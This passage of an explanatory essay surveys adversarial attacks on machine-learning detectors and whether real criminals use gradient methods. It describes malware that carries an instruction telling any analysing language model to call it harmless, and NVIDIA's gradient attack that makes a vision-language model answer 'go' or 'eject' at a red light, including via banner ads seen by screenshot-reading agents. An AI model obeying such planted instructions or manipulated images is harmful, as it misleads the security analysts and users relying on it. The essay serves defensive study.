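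The phishing case is a better match. Criminals altered the logos on fake websites by hand so that people would still recognise the brand but an image classifier would not. The pages got past the model that looked for copied brands, but other parts of the detector flagged them. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, also cites both real pages and academic studies as evidence that attackers can evade such detectors.

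Malware authors have started to try even simpler methods on newer detectors. In 2025 Check Point Research found malware that contained a written instruction for any language model analysing it to report it as harmless. The instruction did not work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware seemed to be an unfinished prototype.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences assumed limits that real attackers do not face. Four of the five researchers, including Ian Goodfellow, worked at Google. They found more than fifty papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input, such as a photograph of a cat, and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by some norm.

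They compared these rules with what an attacker might be able to do in practice.

| What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input, but so slightly that nobody can tell | None that they found convincing |
| Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit anything that looks genuine | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
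| Submit anything that does its job | Spam or malware |
| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

In the boxing example, viewers of the illegal stream want the attacker to succeed. They will put up with a cropped picture or a strange border, so the attacker has no reason to hide the change. A spammer can also write a new message from scratch instead of starting from a random one.

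The same objection applies to the usual example of road signs. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall down in storms, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone would want a sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

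They were similarly doubtful about the patterned eyeglasses. If a guard is watching the door, an intruder would prefer a mask that fools both the guard and the camera. The voice attacks make sense only if someone is close enough to become suspicious and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the assistant announcing a purchase has little reason to disguise the order.

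Even where stealth matters, a norm is a poor measure of it. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with alternating black and white columns, sliding the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The L2 norm of the change is √784, or 28, the largest possible for an image of that size, yet a person might not notice it.

The criticism is convincing for defences whose designers claim to make products more secure. It applies less to several of the attacks in this history, because the hidden voice commands, the eyeglasses and the stickers all involved obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues also exclude research with other aims, such as understanding how networks generalise, which was the main subject of the first two Google papers.

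Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. A city will soon replace a sign lying on the ground, but might leave one with a few stickers on it for months. They argue that an attacker can trade stealth for reliability, while the usual rules fix the amount of stealth in advance.

The rules also usually require a defence to withstand attacks developed after it. A spam filter's owner can collect new spam and retrain the filter, which works if the spammers' methods don't depend on the details of the current filter. Retraining works less well against someone who computes a new attack after every update.

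*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly found it unclear how the standard rules apply to vision models in real use, and noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

### Do attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals use the methods in these papers. The six researchers came from two universities and three companies, including Meta and Norton. The idea for the paper came from a seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said that real attackers guess.

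The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks that, in their words, "have been known for decades". The altered logos came from this study.

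This sample could easily miss a successful gradient attack, because it contained pages that the detector classified with low confidence, close to the boundary between its two answers. Biggio and Roli argued that a sensible attacker would push a page well past that boundary, so that the detector would accept it with high confidence. Such a page would not be among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot "yet" prove the claim in their title, and call for research into how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

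Their evidence about how companies use these models is stronger. Facebook's spam detector had four layers that mixed machine learning with ordinary rules. The first layers were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few events reached. The system did not answer immediately, so a spammer might not know which message had triggered a block or whether a model had been involved. An attack that repeatedly halves a range needs a clear answer to every query, which a detector like this doesn't give.

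A 2021 contest suggests that the number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's costs. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. The quicker method may well be cheaper for a criminal. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm.

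Researchers had given little attention to the money and time involved in such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none measured the time people had spent.

More recent research has not overturned the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that monitor networks for intruders. An outsider cannot see such a system's gradients and usually cannot query it. Many of the values it measures also depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper describes simple, blind changes to network traffic as more practical. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is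 no concrete evidence of a real gradient attack, so it does not independently support the claim.

### Why test against gradients anyway?

One answer to both criticisms is that a gradient attack finds mistakes that already exist, and someone else may find the same mistakes by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses this argument. Its attack uses gradients to decide which values in a file to change, tries many of the suggested changes and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. The paper assumes that this attacker would behave in much the same way, although gradients make the search more efficient by pointing to the changes that matter.

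The one-pixel attack and the label-only searches support this assumption for images, because they found errors without computing the target's gradients.

The argument works only if the test allows the changes real attackers make. A gradient test might well have exposed Cylance's weakness if it could add text to the end of a file, but could have missed it if it allowed only tiny changes to existing values. No test of the face matcher would have prevented the wig fraud, because the matcher made no mistake.

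Attacks also get easier as people turn them into tools. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* describes a short, simple algorithm that uses a substitute model's gradients to guide queries to the target, and reports results as good as the best earlier methods. Free libraries such as CleverHans already contain many of the basic attacks. ProKYC shows that criminals can buy a packaged technical attack without understanding how it works, although it generates fake faces rather than calculating perturbations.

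Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, not finding an adversarial example. If that is right, cheaper software development would remove the main obstacle. But it would also make simple tricks cheaper, so criminals would not necessarily switch to gradient-based attacks.

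Gradient attacks therefore seem more useful for testing a product than for predicting what criminals will do to it. After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center recommended that developers test their models with CleverHans and similar libraries, and keep using other detection methods alongside machine learning. Such methods caught the phishing pages with altered logos. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers who know little about the model, since they are the most common.

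### Models that read both images and text

Many newer models take a picture and a question and reply in words. In January 2026 NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* showed that the old attacks still work on at least one of them, PaliGemma 2, a Google model whose weights are public. PaliGemma 2 converts the picture into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and joins them to the tokens of the question. Its language model, Gemma 2, then writes the answer.

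The demonstration used a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop". The attacker could change the picture but not the question. Before it writes a word, the model gives a raw score to every token it could choose, and the attack minimised

score for "stop" − score for "go"

using projected gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner had used almost the same formula in 2016. The scores changed quickly.

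| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

At step 4, the model was still almost four times as likely to choose "stop" as "go". By step 20, "go" was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

An ordinary traffic-light classifier might have only the labels "stop" and "go", but a language model can write anything. NVIDIA altered a picture to make the model answer "eject" instead, and it did. A developer who had planned only for the first two answers might not have decided how the rest of the system should handle a third. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to check a model's output before acting on it. Altered pictures can also weaken a model's safeguards against harmful answers, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*.

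NVIDIA's attack was white-box, and the attacker also needed to know the exact question. The demonstration involved no vehicle and used only one photograph and one model, so it gives no success rate. NVIDIA also placed the pattern on a white square in the picture to imitate a sticker, but found that the attack depended heavily on exact placement and lighting. A printed sticker would be unlikely to work unless the attacker allowed for different views and lighting, as Eykholt and colleagues had done with stop signs.

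Such a patch may be easier to use on a computer screen than on a street. Some AI agents use a computer by looking at screenshots, and NVIDIA points out that an attacker might control part of the screen by buying a banner advertisement. The attacker can then set the exact colour of each pixel in the advertisement, without a printer, shadows or camera noise distorting the pattern. The pattern would still have to work when its position and size change, and alongside whatever else is on the screen.

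Against a commercial model with secret weights, an attacker would have to rely on transfer or send many queries, and NVIDIA tested neither approach. Research on services that only label images gives conflicting evidence of how well these approaches might work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested attacks directly on cloud services and found the attacks less effective than research papers had claimed. It attributed the difference to several common mistakes in earlier experiments. A year later, Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported fooling four such services with very few queries.

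The two findings may differ partly because Liu, Zhang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. An attack on an assistant that can spend money or send messages would usually need to produce a particular answer, and the earlier attacks on image classifiers suggest that this is much harder to achieve by transfer.
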